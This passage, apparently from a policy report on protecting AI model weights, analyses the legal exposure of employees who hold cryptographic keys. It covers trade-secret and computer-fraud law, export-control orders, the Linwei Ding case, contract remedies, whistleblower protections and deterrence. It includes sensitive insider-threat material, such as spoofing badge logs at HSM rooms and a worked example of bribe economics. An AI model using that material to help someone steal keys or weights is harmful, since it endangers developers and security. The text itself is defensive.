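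Courts have disagreed about whether passwords are trade secrets, and keys raise the same question. In *State Analysis v. American Financial Services Association* (2009), a federal court in Virginia held that passwords to a database were not trade secrets because they had no value of their own. In *Therapeutic Research Faculty v. NBTY* (2007), a federal court in California allowed a trade-secret claim over a username and password to proceed. Both were civil cases, and neither involved a key that someone could use to impersonate every device on a network.

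Prosecutors can avoid the question by charging an attempt or a conspiracy, which carry the same maximum sentences as the completed crime. The secret would then be the research code that crosses the links, and handing over the key would be a substantial step toward stealing it. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), an appeals court held that prosecutors in attempt and conspiracy cases need not prove that the target was really a trade secret. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the custodian wanted the foreign service to get the code.

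### When copying a file is computer fraud

The computer-fraud statute punishes people who obtain information from a computer without authorization or by exceeding their authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who looked up a license plate for money had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database regardless of his motive.

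A custodian who was entitled to open the folder with the old key file would have the same defense. If the company had barred custodians from that laptop, copying the file would be a crime, with a maximum of five years in prison if he did it for money. The separation of duties described earlier, in which custodians have no login on the encryptors or the HSM, therefore has a legal as well as a technical benefit. The company should write down each custodian's access limits, so that nobody can later claim he thought he had permission.

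The same statute lets a company sue for its losses once they reach $5,000 in a year, including the cost of responding to the intrusion. Investigating a copied authority key would easily cost more than that.

### Export controls and the order on Anthropic's models

Under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (15 CFR 734.19), anyone who would need a license to send technology or software to a person also needs one to give that person "access information", such as a decryption key or network access code, if he knows that doing so will release the technology or software. Prosecutors could therefore charge the custodian before the foreign recipient had read anything.

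Showing that the traffic needs a license is difficult. The Biden administration created an export classification for some model weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. A new rule formally removed the classification on November 19, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The remaining controls mainly cover particular recipients, such as the military intelligence services of China and Russia, and particular technologies, such as advanced chip designs. Giving a key to China's army might need a license when giving it to a friendly country's civilian agency would not.

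This can change quickly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. A second letter on June 26 allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and certain partners to use Mythos 5 without a license. Commerce withdrew the license requirement entirely on June 30, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

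For those 18 days, a custodian who gave almost any foreigner a key that opened the Mythos weights would have risked an export charge carrying up to 20 years in prison. The same act on July 1 would have carried no such risk under that order. A defendant could also have challenged the order. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and that three of its own advisory opinions had treated remote access to software as something other than an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

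Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that these orders are private letters, which Commerce regularly sends to chip exporters and does not publish. Since an export crime has to be willful, a custodian who had never heard of the letter would have a good defense. A developer that receives one should therefore tell its custodians in writing the same day and have them sign for it.

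A letter of this kind could also shut custodians out. If three of an authority's seven custodians were foreign persons, the company might have to take away their smart cards until it had a license. The remaining four would still have to supply three approvals. If each is unavailable on 20 percent of days, as assumed earlier, they would fall short about 18 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent with all seven. The regulations do not count green-card holders as foreign persons, but Anthropic described the order as covering any foreign national, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). A company should therefore have a lawyer interpret the letter before it locks anyone out.

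### The case of Linwei Ding

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is the best available guide to what happens when an employee of an AI developer copies its secrets. Ding, who joined Google in 2019, uploaded confidential files about its AI supercomputers to his personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left, he downloaded them to his own computer. By then he had founded a company in China, Zhisuan, that planned to build systems for training large models.

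In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding did not apply to a Chinese government talent program until later in 2023.

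The trade-secret convictions stood. Ding's lawyers argued at trial that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026), but the jury convicted him. The verdict is encouraging for a company whose custodian has copied a key but not passed it on, although a key may lack the obvious value of Google's design documents.

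Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that on September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. It gives his fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives $25,000. The seven remaining counts carried a combined maximum of 70 years.

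The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The short sentence matters for keys because federal sentencing guidelines measure this kind of crime largely by financial loss. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers sought a range of zero to six months, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge went above that range because he thought it did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft. A custodian who gave away an unused key could make the same argument, and the company's loss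 might be only the cost of building a new authority.

Other engineers have received similar sentences. Anthony Levandowski, who took files from Google's self-driving car project and later joined Uber, got 18 months, according to the Justice Department, although his judge called the theft "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". President Trump pardoned him before he served any of his sentence. Peter Kim, who used Broadcom's secrets at a start-up based in China, got eight months, according to the Justice Department's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*.

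A custodian who dealt directly with a foreign intelligence officer would probably fare worse than Ding, because prosecutors could much more easily prove that he intended to help a foreign government. But a careful officer may pose as a consultant for a rival company. If the custodian believed him, prosecutors would be left with ordinary trade-secret theft.

Ding also had an intern use his Google badge so that he would seem to be in the office while he was in China. Someone could do the same at an HSM room if the door log records only badges, so the audit step that compares signatures with the log also needs a camera or a fingerprint reader.

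The government can also punish those who receive stolen secrets. On October 19, the State Department used a 2023 law against trade-secret theft to sanction Zhisuan, along with the Chinese start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it. According to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026), MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan. Sanctions would do little to deter an intelligence service, though they may deter a venture firm that wants American partners.

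The most recent criminal case involves an OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026 over an alleged hidden recording device. He has pleaded not guilty, so the case is not yet evidence about penalties.

### What a company can do itself

A company's main advantage over a prosecutor is speed. Ding was sentenced more than four years after his first upload. A developer can cancel a custodian's smart card and logins within minutes, and should do so before confronting him so that he cannot destroy evidence or use the key again. The company needs only a reasonable suspicion, and it can keep paying him while it investigates. With one of seven custodians suspended, the chance of having fewer than the three needed for a quorum rises from 0.5 percent to about 1.7 percent, so there is little operational reason to wait.

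Dismissal is simple in most of the United States, where either side can normally end the job at any time. But it leaves the company with less leverage, because a suspended employee who wants to keep his job has much more reason than a dismissed one to hand over his devices and answer questions.

The company can then sue under 18 U.S.C. 1836, which lets the owner of a trade secret ask a federal court for damages and for an order to return the secret or stop using it. The court can add up to twice the damages if the theft was willful and malicious. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files about its Grok chatbot before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A federal judge soon ordered him to surrender his devices and online accounts for inspection. A developer that needs to find every copy of a key would find such an order more useful than damages.

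A breach-of-contract claim is easier to prove, because the company does not have to show that a key has value or that the custodian meant to help anyone. The appointment letter only has to forbid copying. But the damages may be small compared with the custodian's pay. If replacing an authority and investigating the theft take 200 hours at $200 an hour, the company can claim $40,000, perhaps a tenth of the custodian's annual pay. The contract can set damages in advance, but a court may refuse to enforce a figure far above any likely loss.

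Pay is hard to recover. California's Labor Code 221 forbids an employer to take back wages it has already paid. Since January 2026, another California law, AB 692, has limited new contracts that make workers repay money when they leave, with an exception for some signing bonuses. But a company can normally cancel a dismissed employee's unvested shares (those he does not yet own). According to xAI, Li had already sold about $7 million of its stock.

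A developer can instead offer custodians a bonus that they earn only after a clean handover and, say, a year without a finding against them. The developer never has to recover this money because it has not yet paid it. Losing a bonus worth half a year's pay would cost a custodian far more than the contract claim above.

Developers should write the conditions narrowly, because a custodian who thinks his bonus depends on keeping the company's embarrassments quiet is less likely to report a missing key. Vox reported in May 2024 that under OpenAI's exit documents, former employees could lose vested equity if they refused to sign a promise never to criticize the company. Sam Altman apologized, and OpenAI dropped the terms.

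### Former custodians and whistleblowers

A developer in California cannot stop a former custodian from joining a competitor. Section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code makes non-compete terms void. Two laws in force since 2024 also make it unlawful to include such a term in an employment contract and apply the ban even to contracts signed in another state. Federal trade-secret law does not change this, since a court may not use it to stop a person from taking a job merely because of what he knows.

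The government can restrict former staff more than a private developer can. A federal statute bars people who held certain intelligence jobs from working for a foreign government for at least 30 months after leaving. In California, the SL5 Task Force's restrictions on departing SenL-5 staff cannot include such a ban. They can require a former custodian to keep secrets, return his cards and answer questions during a later investigation. The company can also pay him to stay on for a few months without access, but he may leave whenever he likes.

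These limits do less harm for keys than for research ideas, because a company can replace keys that a departing employee may have copied but cannot make an engineer forget a new training method. A former custodian whose smart card no longer works is of little use to a foreign intelligence service, although he still knows where the devices are and who guards them.

Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures that a contract forbids. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833, a person is not liable under trade-secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime. An employer that leaves this out of its confidentiality agreements loses the right to extra damages and legal fees. California's Labor Code 1102.5 forbids retaliation against employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, adds protection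 for employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may well include the custodians of keys that protect the weights.

A custodian might report that his company had told a regulator it used two-person control when it did not. He can prove that with logs and a page of the register, without revealing any key. The company's contract could explicitly allow reports to the authorities in every case while forbidding anyone to hand over the key itself. Most whistleblower protections would not cover a custodian who gave a key to a newspaper.

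### Whether long sentences deter spies

The argument for severe penalties is that few people will risk life in prison for money, and that a company is an easier target if people who steal from it face a year at most. This argument has some force, since a possible life sentence may well deter a custodian who is in debt but otherwise honest more than the prospect of losing his job.

People who faced the most severe penalties have sold keys anyway. Joseph Helmich, a US Army warrant officer who looked after cryptographic material in Paris, began selling it to the Soviet Union in 1963, ten years after the Rosenbergs' execution. The government arrested him in 1981, and he received a life sentence. John Walker began a few years after Helmich, and his accomplice Jerry Whitworth received 365 years in prison. Both sentences came too late to deter the others from starting, but the law had allowed such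 sentences all along.

These cases cannot show whether long sentences deter custodians, because nobody knows how many considered selling a key and decided against it. Evidence from ordinary crime is clearer. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than lengthening an already long sentence. Spies may plan more carefully than burglars, so longer sentences could have more or less effect on them. Helmich stayed free for 18 years after his first sale, and Walker for about as long, so both had reason to think they would not be caught.

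Penalties help protect a private company by raising the bribe a custodian would demand for a key. As a rough example, suppose a custodian would pay $2 million to avoid a year in prison. With a 25 percent chance of being caught and serving one year, his expected cost is $500,000. A ten-year sentence would raise that to $5 million, while a 75 percent chance of serving one year would raise it to $1.5 million. Either change would discourage a buyer with a small budget, but not the adversary in the SL5 draft, who can spend up to $1 billion. No sentence deters a custodian whose family a foreign service has threatened.

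In interviews for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how rivals might steal research ideas, security experts rated recruiting and manipulating people as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including the weakest. They were judging the theft of ideas, which are easier to steal than a key in an HSM, but people with access to keys face the same approaches.

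A company cannot lengthen a prison sentence, but it can raise the chance of detecting key theft. If each custodian has a 30 percent chance of reporting a bribe offer, a spy who must bribe one custodian faces a 30 percent chance of exposure. If he must bribe three, and they decide independently, the chance rises to about 66 percent (1 − 0.7³). Checking daily which certificates the encryptors accept raises the chance further.

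Harsh penalties also give people a reason to hide mistakes. A developer should promise in writing that nobody will be dismissed for an honest mistake they promptly report, and should reserve dismissal and lawsuits for people who copy keys deliberately or conceal a loss.
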